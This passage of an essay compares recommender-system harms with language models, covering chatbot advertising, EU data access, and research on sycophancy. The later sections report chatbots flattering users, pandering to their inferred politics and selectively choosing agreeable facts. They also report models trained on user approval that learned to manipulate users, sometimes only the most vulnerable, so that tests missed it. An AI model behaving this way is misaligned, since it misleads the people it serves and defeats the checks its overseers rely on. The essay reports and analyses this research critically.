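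effect of changing the whole platform = (b + s) / (1 − m), if m is between −1 and 1

In an experiment on a few thousand scattered people, authors don't change what they write and everyone else's feelings stay the same, so the difference between the treated and control groups is just b.

| Invented example | b | s | m | Experiment on individuals | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others don't matter | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
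| Calmer people calm their friends | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Only authors respond | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | −4 |
| Authors find nastier ways to succeed | −1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

The third case is the one that matters for the experiments on Facebook. In that case, they would have found nothing even though the ranking had a larger effect on the country than any of them has measured on individuals. A null result still isn't evidence of a large hidden effect, because s and m are unknown and need their own measurements.

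Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to become more effective as users change what they share and as politicians and journalists change what they write. They cite research in which less polarized people liked and shared less polarizing content, and they think politicians and journalists would write more constructively if doing so brought them readers. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform could change far more of what its users see.

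This is plausible, given that European parties told Facebook that they had made their posts harsher to suit its ranking. If they were telling the truth, such effects can be substantial. But the same history is a reason for caution, because people who write for a living are good at finding out what a ranking promotes. Once they know that a classifier moves insults down and compassion up, some will write attacks in compassionate language.

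### Experiments that could measure the whole effect

To measure s and m, researchers have to change the surroundings of some people and not others.

The most direct way to measure collective effects is to randomize places instead of people. A company could introduce a new ranking for everyone in 20 randomly chosen regions, keep the old one in 20 others, and survey people in all 40. Most of a user's friends would then have the same ranking as she does, and local politicians would have a reason to adapt to it. National politicians would not have that reason, and randomizing whole countries to include them would leave far fewer places to compare.

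Such experiments need many more people, because people in the same region tend to resemble one another. The usual correction divides the number of people by:

1 + (people per region − 1) × (share of the variation that lies between regions)

If the team surveys 250 people in each of the 40 regions, and 2% of the variation in their ratings lies between regions, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of about 6. The 10,000 people then provide about as much information as 1,700 people scattered across the country. The survey might detect a large effect on the whole population, but it would easily miss one of a degree or two.

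A company could also divide users into clusters of people who mostly interact with one another, and give the new ranking to whole clusters. Or it could give the ranking to 10% of users in some clusters and 90% in others, then compare the users in each kind of cluster who still had the old feed. Any difference between these two groups would have to come from the people around them.

Stray and colleagues point to a related method, the peer encouragement design, in which researchers randomly encourage some of a person's friends to do something and then measure the effect on that person. Here, researchers could give some of her friends a calmer feed, leave her own feed unchanged, and see whether her feelings change. This would help estimate m but not s, because a senator has no reason to write differently when only a few people's feeds are calmer.

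Measuring s requires an experiment on authors. A platform could pick politicians and news outlets at random and apply the new weights to their posts for all their readers. If those authors were writing more civilly than the others after a few months, the company would know that its ranking affects what people write. Neither a survey of readers nor a comparison of two feeds can establish this. But authors would also copy whatever they saw succeeding for their rivals, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect.

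Outsiders can't run most of these experiments, since a browser extension changes only the feeds of people who install it. They can study changes that companies make for their own reasons, especially if a change reaches some countries months before others. To do this, they need to know what changed and when. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the European Union's Digital Services Act could give researchers the access they need if regulators enforce it properly. They also note that Facebook had not updated their source data since 2022.

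Researchers could also use a platform where users can choose a ranking that no single company controls. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system for users of Bluesky, a network similar to X. If enough people in one community adopted such a feed, researchers could see whether the accounts its members follow began to post differently. But people who volunteer for a calmer feed are probably calmer already, so researchers would still need to choose at random which communities get it first.

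## The argument from recommender systems to language models

Experiments leave the size of recommender systems' collective harms uncertain, but writers who warn about AI often treat those harms as settled. A well-known example is *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit critical of social media. They called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and language models the second. Social media engineers had only tried to maximize engagement, they said, and the results included addiction, polarization, fake news and a breakdown in democracy. They argued that if a fairly simple technology could do so much damage, a far more powerful one could do worse.

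Harris and Raskin put most of the blame on competition. In their view, any technology that confers power starts a race, and the race ends badly unless the competitors coordinate. Social media companies raced for attention, and Harris and Raskin expected chatbot companies to race for intimacy, with the winner being the chatbot that had the closest relationship with its user.

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier compare social media and AI in more detail. They list five attributes of social media that have harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a service) and monopolization. They think AI has all five, though they consider none harmful in itself.

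The shared argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Simple recommender systems caused large collective harms.
2. They did so by pursuing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, on an enormous scale and with feedback loops.
3. Language models share these features.
4. Greater capability enlarges the effect.

So we should expect language models to do more harm than recommender systems did.

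The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Even if the argument fails, language models could be worse than recommender systems for some other reason, such as criminals using them for scams.

Much of Harris and Raskin's case depends on such reasons. They concede that the second contact is "not even optimizing for anything in particular," and go on to list blackmail, cyber weapons and automated fraud, which are harms that people do on purpose with a powerful tool. We can learn little about these harms from the history of recommender systems, whose designers meant no harm.

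### How much harm there was

Harris and Raskin say in their talk that social media was enough to "break humanity," but the experiments on feeds found only small effects on people's politics, or none. They also blame YouTube for sending people down rabbit holes into "micro cults," but Budak and colleagues' review found that its recommendations rarely led to extremist channels. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2022 survey in which Americans blamed social media for polarization and misinformation. The survey is good evidence of what Americans believe, but those beliefs could be wrong.

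A defender of the argument can reply that experiments on scattered individuals miss any harm that reaches everyone. This is a fair point, but it shows only that large harms are possible.

Engagement ranking showed people more hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have, and it probably encouraged some parties to write harsher ones. Facebook was slow to correct it after its own staff had found the problem. This evidence justifies caution about language models, but it doesn't support a forecast that assumes recommender systems caused democracy to break down.

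### How much the proxy explains

People, politics and older media may also have caused most of the effects attributed to recommender systems. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare language models with print, markets and bureaucracies instead of social media. They write that all of these technologies provoked justified worries about misinformation, bias, and culture becoming too uniform or too fragmented. Print raised these worries without ranking anything by predicted clicks. If similar problems accompany every new way of organizing information, a ranking formula can explain only part of them. Twitter users had also divided by party before Twitter ranked its feed.

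Still, the formula made some difference, as Facebook found when it stopped counting the angry reaction.

The comparison with older institutions also helps the argument in a way that Farrell and colleagues may not have intended. They describe how central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability built up until the 2008 crisis. Market prices similarly leave out the damage from carbon emissions. In both cases, people acted on a simplified measure, and harm grew in what it left out.

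This suggests a broader premise, that it is dangerous for a whole society to rely on a poor measure, whether a central bank or a ranking algorithm uses it. This premise applies more easily to language models, but it gives us no particular reason to expect echo chambers or polarization from them, because the harm depends on what their measures omit.

### Whether chatbots are similar enough

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI with social media feature by feature. Both learn from data and adapt to their users, and it is hard to see how either reaches its results. But a social platform connects people with one another and keeps serving content for as long as they stay, while a chatbot is the user's conversation partner and usually gives one answer, then waits.

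| | Recommender system on social media | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predicted engagement | Predicting text, then giving answers that people or other models rate highly |
| Source of content | Mostly other users | The model, drawing on its training text and sometimes the web |
| Links between users | Follows, replies and reshares | None in an ordinary chat, though many people use the same model |
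| Number of providers | A few large platforms, hard to leave because friends are there | Several, easier to leave, with ChatGPT in the lead |
| Visibility to researchers | Many posts are public, but each person's feed is not | Anyone can question the model, but other people's chats are private |

Chats are private, so a false answer doesn't set off a cascade. The person who receives it may repeat it, but the chatbot has no button for sharing it with her followers. This removes one of the main ways a small change in ranking can have a large effect.

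A chatbot could also have a collective effect because so many people consult the same one. Suppose a thousand newspapers misjudge a drug's safety, half making it sound too safe and half too dangerous. Their errors roughly cancel across the country. If everyone instead asks one chatbot that makes the drug sound slightly too safe, nothing cancels the error. On this account, the typical collective effect would be a shared bias, which might even bring people's opinions closer together, as some researchers claim chatbots do.

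A chatbot's maker also gets the blame for what it produces. When Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, people blamed Google, whereas Facebook can point out that a user wrote the offending post. This gives AI companies a strong reason to prevent any answer that would look terrible in a screenshot. It gives them much less reason to prevent a slight pattern that emerges across millions of chats, such as a habit of agreeing with users, because no single screenshot would reveal it.

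Competition might help too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites research in which 80% of people who use AI tools had tried ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot, so at least 28% had tried both ChatGPT and Gemini. People can also switch chatbots without persuading their friends to move. But Sanders and Schneier expect a different kind of lock-in, in which an assistant that has learned the details of someone's life would be hard to give up. Some people already treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist.

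### What chatbot companies are paid for

When Appel made her comparison in 2024, social media companies relied on advertising, while the leading AI companies leaned toward subscriptions with a free basic version, as she noted. That difference has since narrowed. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads in the United States. By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, the annual rate was $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion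 after a spike on Cyber Monday.

The ads appear only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, as CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* notes. People on the Free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026) reports that the ads have reached 43.4% of eligible users in the United States and 27.8% in Mexico.

Advertising changes what an extra message is worth:

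profit from a subscriber = monthly fee − messages × cost per message

profit from an ad-funded user = messages × (ad revenue per message − cost per message)

Suppose a message costs the company 0.1 cents and brings in an average of 0.3 cents in ads on the free plan. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month doubles her use from 1,000 messages a month to 2,000, the company's monthly profit from her falls from $19 to $18. If a free user does the same, the profit from that user rises from $2 to $4. Subscriptions still give the company some incentive to increase use, since people cancel services they hardly use, but it doesn't earn more from every additional message.

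OpenAI promises to label ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." According to Digiday's *OpenAI's ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*, most advertisers' spending now pays for clicks, so a chat about hotels is worth more to OpenAI than a long, aimless conversation. In its first test, OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. As long as that rule lasts, political arguments earn the company nothing directly from ads, so it has less reason to encourage them than a social platform does.

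Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the ads in February 2026. She compared OpenAI's direction to Facebook's in a New York Times essay, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she doesn't object to ads as such. Users have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her fear that ads based on this information could manipulate them. She gives no evidence that this has happened, but she points out that OpenAI's promises are weak because the company can change them.

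Sanders and Schneier warned in 2024 that AI companies would come under pressure to put ads into conversations, and that users would struggle to tell a good recommendation from a paid one. Ads arrived within two years, but so far they appear in labeled boxes. Paid recommendations could become harder to recognize if companies pay for the conversation itself. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to CNA.

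Harris has also changed his emphasis. In a later conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, he points out that many AI companies aren't profitable and says they are really racing for technological dominance. If he is right, the race could still lead companies to release systems carelessly, but engagement would no longer be its main motive.

In September 2025, Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched a similar app called Sora. A feed that selects generated videos by predicted engagement is a recommender system, so the lessons from earlier recommender systems apply to it directly rather than by analogy. On YouTube, uploaders had to notice that lurid thumbnails attracted clicks before they could supply more of them. A company that both generates and ranks videos could make that adjustment itself, much faster, and fit each video to one viewer.

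### Whether capability makes things worse

A more capable system might also be better at giving people what they would want on reflection. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a system drafts a number of answers and delivers the one that scores highest on the company's measure. Let ρ be the correlation between that measure and how much an answer benefits the user, by her own considered judgment. If both follow a bell curve, then, in standard deviations above an average answer:

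expected benefit = ρ × expected score of the best draft

The best of 10 drafts scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. A more capable system is like one that can choose from more drafts.

| Correlation between measure and benefit | Best of 10 drafts | Best of 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.77 | +1.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −0.65 |

The premise is correct that a more capable system has a larger effect, but whether it helps or harms people depends on the measure.

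Language models could also improve how recommender systems measure what users want. A furious reply to a post doesn't show whether the user wants more posts like that one, but a chatbot can ask her, and she can say that she would rather read about gardening. Nothing comparable was possible when Facebook chose its ranking weights in 2018.

A measure that tracks what people want among ordinary answers may fail for extreme ones, as clicks became a poor guide to what YouTube viewers liked once uploaders tried to maximize them. A system that searches many more possible answers may find some that score very well for the wrong reasons, so a company can't assume that last year's measure will work for the next model. Even if the company can discover what people want on reflection, it still has to choose that over whatever brings in more money. The history of recommender systems therefore gives more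 reason to examine the measures than to predict a particular disaster.

### Lessons for companies and governments

Measures of success are easiest to change before anyone depends on them. By 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to remove the reshare boost more widely if doing so would significantly reduce the interactions Facebook had pursued for two years. Harris and Raskin similarly urge action before AI becomes "entangled" with society. A chatbot company could decide now to judge its product by whether people say a month later that its advice helped them, not by how many messages they sent.

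Outsiders also need a way to check such a decision. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* suggests measures that would make OpenAI's promises binding: regular independent audits of AI advertising systems, a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align the models, and a ban on paid influence over answers.

Twitter's long-running control group made possible some of the best research on ranking. A chatbot company could keep a small random group of users on a version that never trains on users' ratings or never shows ads, and compare them with other users after a year. The company would have to start early, because no untouched group remains once everyone has used the new version for years.

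Appel draws on the troubles of social media researchers to argue that researchers need data access that doesn't suddenly end, permission to publish, and legal protection for legitimate research ("safe harbors"). The dispute over Meta's emergency measures in 2020 suggests that they should also get a dated record of changes to the system. Such a record would matter at least as much for chatbots, because their makers often replace the whole model.

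Some proposals hardly depend on the comparison. Sanders and Schneier want stronger antitrust enforcement, limits on advertising, publicly run AI, and rules that let people move their data to a competitor. Users who can take their chat history elsewhere are better off whether or not chatbots polarize anyone. Farrell and colleagues point out that when older technologies needed restraining, people had to campaign for libel law, peer review and deposit insurance, and keep revising them.

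### How far European data access reaches

The European Union has already applied part of its social media law to one chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (August 31, 2026) named ChatGPT a "very large online search engine." The threshold for that designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026), OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, and no other chatbot had received the designation before.

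OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess the risks its service poses to elections, health, minors and fundamental rights, submit to a yearly outside audit, keep a public archive of its ads and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of access to data under the Digital Services Act. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks or the company's response to them. National regulators vet the researchers under rules described in Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This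 includes a great many posts on X but probably little on ChatGPT, because conversations there are private.

Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets apply, so even vetted researchers may not get everything they ask for. A larger uncertainty is whether the law covers ordinary chats, since the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine and many conversations involve no search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. If it treats ChatGPT the same way, researchers could study how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not how it advises someone about a divorce.

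Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission will be able to investigate related systems "where applicable," which doesn't settle whether the chat function is one.

Other chatbots without their own designation must give researchers access to data under Article 40 only if they are part of a designated platform. Grok is built into X, which already has this duty. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the outcome for ChatGPT would have been different if it had also been part of a social network. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) predicts that the makers of other assistants that search the web will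 study the decision closely, because the Commission judged ChatGPT by what it does rather than by what OpenAI calls it.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. To study a slight tilt in private conversations, researchers would need a representative sample of chats with the users' identities removed, and nobody yet knows whether Article 40(4) entitles them to one. Researchers don't need OpenAI's help to ask people to donate their chats, but donors are unlikely to be typical users and may leave out the conversations that matter most.

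## Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Outside researchers can't read other people's chats, so they have documented sycophancy by questioning chatbots themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a mild example. A chatbot will probably say yes if asked whether movies are getting longer, and also if asked whether they are getting shorter.

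United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* applies the term "echo chamber" to a single user and a chatbot, but such a pair doesn't ordinarily meet the strict definition, which requires a group that discounts outsiders. The chatbot isn't a member of any side, and it may be agreeing with the user's opponents in other chats at the same time. Its agreement alone also doesn't teach the user to distrust other people. If the chatbot leaves out facts because of what the user seems to believe, the user is in a filter bubble.

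Some chatbot users come closer to being in an echo chamber. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. He was relying on one source and had shut out the people most likely to contradict it.

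A single case like this is not an emergent effect, but a slight tilt toward agreement across millions of chats could be.

### Why training rewards agreement

Preference training rewards what raters prefer, and people like to hear that they are right. O'Brien (2026) reports in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* that researchers at the AI company Anthropic concluded that human preference judgments are probably one cause of sycophancy.

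Even a weak preference can have a strong effect. Suppose raters compare answers that are equally good except that one flatters the user, and they choose the flattering one 60% of the time. By the formula for reward models given earlier, the reward model will score flattery about 0.405 points higher. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the model, and the training works perfectly, the standard result is:

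new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

With a β of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of nearly 60. A model that used to flatter in half of its answers would flatter in 98% of them, even though four raters in ten preferred the plain answer. With a β of 0.5, it would flatter in 69%. Developers can also counteract the preference by rewarding accuracy, and the result then depends on the weight given to each reward.

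Users' ratings probably favor agreement more than those of paid raters do. A paid rater can consult written instructions and has no stake in the answer, but a user who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother has a large stake in it.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models directly on such approval, using simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Some manipulated only the users who were easiest to manipulate and behaved well with everyone else, so a test on typical users could have missed the problem. Training on approval had created the same incentive to change users that earlier research had found in simulated recommender systems. Within months, a company had a related problem with real users.

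### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. It called this an early assessment and did not report how the update would have behaved without the ratings, so the size of their effect is unknown.

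OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small number of users seemed to like it in a trial, and OpenAI launched it largely because of that result. The trial was a poor check because it measured users' approval, which had also been used to train the model and had helped cause the problem.

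The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over such behavior even when user trials look good.

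Facebook took years to undo its ranking changes, while OpenAI reversed this update in days, probably in part because the flattery was so blatant. A model only slightly more agreeable than the last one might have passed the same trial and stayed in use.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement of sycophancy and its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They tested 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on three sets of messages and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They left out answers that didn't clearly take a side.

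On the first set, 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 48% more often than human respondents, who did so 39% of the time. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

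Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The figure seems to be in percentage points, because the paper's charts show differences from the human rate. In that case the models endorsed users about 87% of the time on ordinary requests, more than twice as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports instead that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view, which would put the models at about 58%.

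The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7, and the table compares those who got the sycophantic version with those who got the critical one.

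| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain the difference. A warmer tone did not change these judgments. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI, but it influenced them just as much.

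Participants also rated the flattering model's answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again, and many described it as objective or fair. A company that chose between the two models by ratings or return visits would therefore choose the one that made people less willing to apologize.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them humbler. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been in the right.

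Participants in these experiments had only one exchange or conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, including one that lasted three weeks, with 3,075 participants. It found that sycophantic AI immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they usually look for in close relationships, but over the following weeks, people who used it became less satisfied with their real social lives.

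The 11 models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, and companies have released several generations since. The newer models may have higher or lower rates. To find out, researchers would have to ask them the same questions, which they can do because the test is published.

### Political certainty

A chatbot's agreement can also make people surer of their political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, others with a version instructed to question them, and others with the ordinary model. A control group talked about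 cats and dogs.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty across the experiments.

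These effects came from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. The ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly change how extreme people's views were, although the researchers had expected it to. So a model can side with a user in a family quarrel without making her views on gun control more extreme. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, by contrast, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so those results are more relevant to ordinary use.

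The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If a company made its chatbot less gushing but the chatbot still chose facts that suited the user, most of the political effect could therefore remain.

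People consistently chose the agreeable chatbots over the disagreeable ones. They also considered the agreeable ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This perception of bias is the finding most relevant to echo chambers, because someone who takes disagreement as a sign of bias has a reason to discount anyone who disagrees. But participants judged a chatbot after a brief conversation, and the study doesn't establish that they came to trust their neighbors or newspapers any less.

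### Guessing what the user believes

Rathje's chatbots had instructions to agree or disagree. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary chatbots adapt to users who never state their politics. In January and February 2026, they had a DeepSeek language model play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok, and the researchers repeated the conversations 100 times.

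*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative characters, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims depending on who seemed to be asking. The effect was strongest with extreme and confrontational characters, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged users to act on their views.

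The 60–90% figure probably overstates how much the chatbots pander. The simulated users had instructions to persuade the chatbot, which most real people asking about vaccines don't try to do. Some of the simulated users were also right. The centrist character believed that vaccines are broadly safe and that American elections are generally secure, so a chatbot could agree simply by being accurate. The differences in confidence are better evidence of pandering, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who asks.

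If real users get the same treatment, the result is close to the filter bubble that Pariser feared. On X, researchers found the opposite: the ranked feed showed people more posts from the other side. One reason may be that people reply to posts that annoy them but don't give a thumbs-up to chatbot answers that annoy them.

This kind of adaptation makes it harder to measure a chatbot's own politics. Researchers usually give models a fixed questionnaire, and the leading models score as left-wing. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that these tests partly measure how a model adapts to the kind of person it infers is asking. If so, a model that gives left-wing answers to a researcher may answer someone else differently.

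The longer someone uses a chatbot, the more information it has to adapt to. Researchers at MIT and Penn State had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and examined how five language models gave personal advice and explained political topics. According to Penn State's account, the context of earlier conversation made four of the five models more agreeable, even when this could make their answers less accurate. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The two-week study is too small to establish how common the effect is, but it suggests that tests using a single question may underestimate sycophancy.

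### How an ideal reasoner can be misled

The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which people became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues, a team mostly from MIT, built a mathematical model to test whether this could also happen to a perfectly logical person, or only to people who are gullible or already ill.

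In their model, a woman is deciding whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out only 50% confident of it. In each round she states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so at 50% she is equally likely to say that vaccines are safe or that they aren't. The chatbot has two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise pointing the other way. It reports one, and she updates her beliefs assuming it chose without bias.

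Suppose she says that she has doubts about the flu shot, and the chatbot answers with a report of a severe allergic reaction. Such a fact has a 60% chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe, so by Bayes' rule:

new belief that vaccines are dangerous = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

She is now 60% confident in the false belief, which makes her more likely to voice the same doubt next round and get another fact that supports it. Each such reply multiplies the odds she gives the belief by 1.5. Once the replies supporting it outnumber those against it by twelve, her confidence exceeds 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic.

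They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an unbiased chatbot, the woman almost never reached 99% confidence in the false belief. With a chatbot that always flattered her and invented facts when necessary, she reached it half the time. Even a chatbot that flattered her in only one reply in ten misled her significantly more often than an unbiased one. A chatbot that invented facts at random did less damage, so the agreement caused some of the harm.

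An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. This helps, but a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose it always picks the more agreeable of its two true facts. If she voices the false belief, it can support her unless both facts point to the truth, so it supports her 64% of the time. If she voices the true belief, it has to contradict her only when both facts point the wrong way, which happens 16% of the time. If p is her confidence in the false belief:

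chance that the reply supports the false belief = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

| Her confidence in the false belief | Unbiased chatbot | Chatbot that picks agreeable truths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% |

In the model of these conversations, the agreeable chatbot is at first no more misleading than the unbiased one. But once the user is more than about 71% confident in the false belief, the agreeable chatbot's replies are more likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it. A user who starts at even odds passes that level after three more replies for the false belief than against it. This provides one explanation for Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts can change people's attitudes.

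Chandra and colleagues also tested a user who has been warned that the chatbot may be sycophantic and who estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She is misled much less often, and she can recognize a chatbot that flatters constantly. But moderate flattery still misleads her significantly more often than an unbiased chatbot does, and selected truths are harder for her to detect than made-up claims.

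That result is less alarming than it sounds. By a general rule of probability, someone who starts at even odds and interprets the evidence correctly will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. The warning therefore removes most of the danger for an ideal reasoner, but real people may not use it as well. Torres suspected that his chatbot was flattering him and continued to spiral. Small rates also matter when a product has so many users, since one in 1,000 of a billion people is a million.

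In the model, half of the unwarned users with the most sycophantic chatbot end up believing the truth, so United Nations University is wrong to claim that the model proves the spiral is "structurally guaranteed." Chandra and colleagues suggest that 50–70% is a realistic level of sycophancy, based on SycEval, a study of factual questions. But Iyer explains that SycEval also counted cases in which the user was right and the chatbot corrected itself, so the rate of harmful agreement must be lower.

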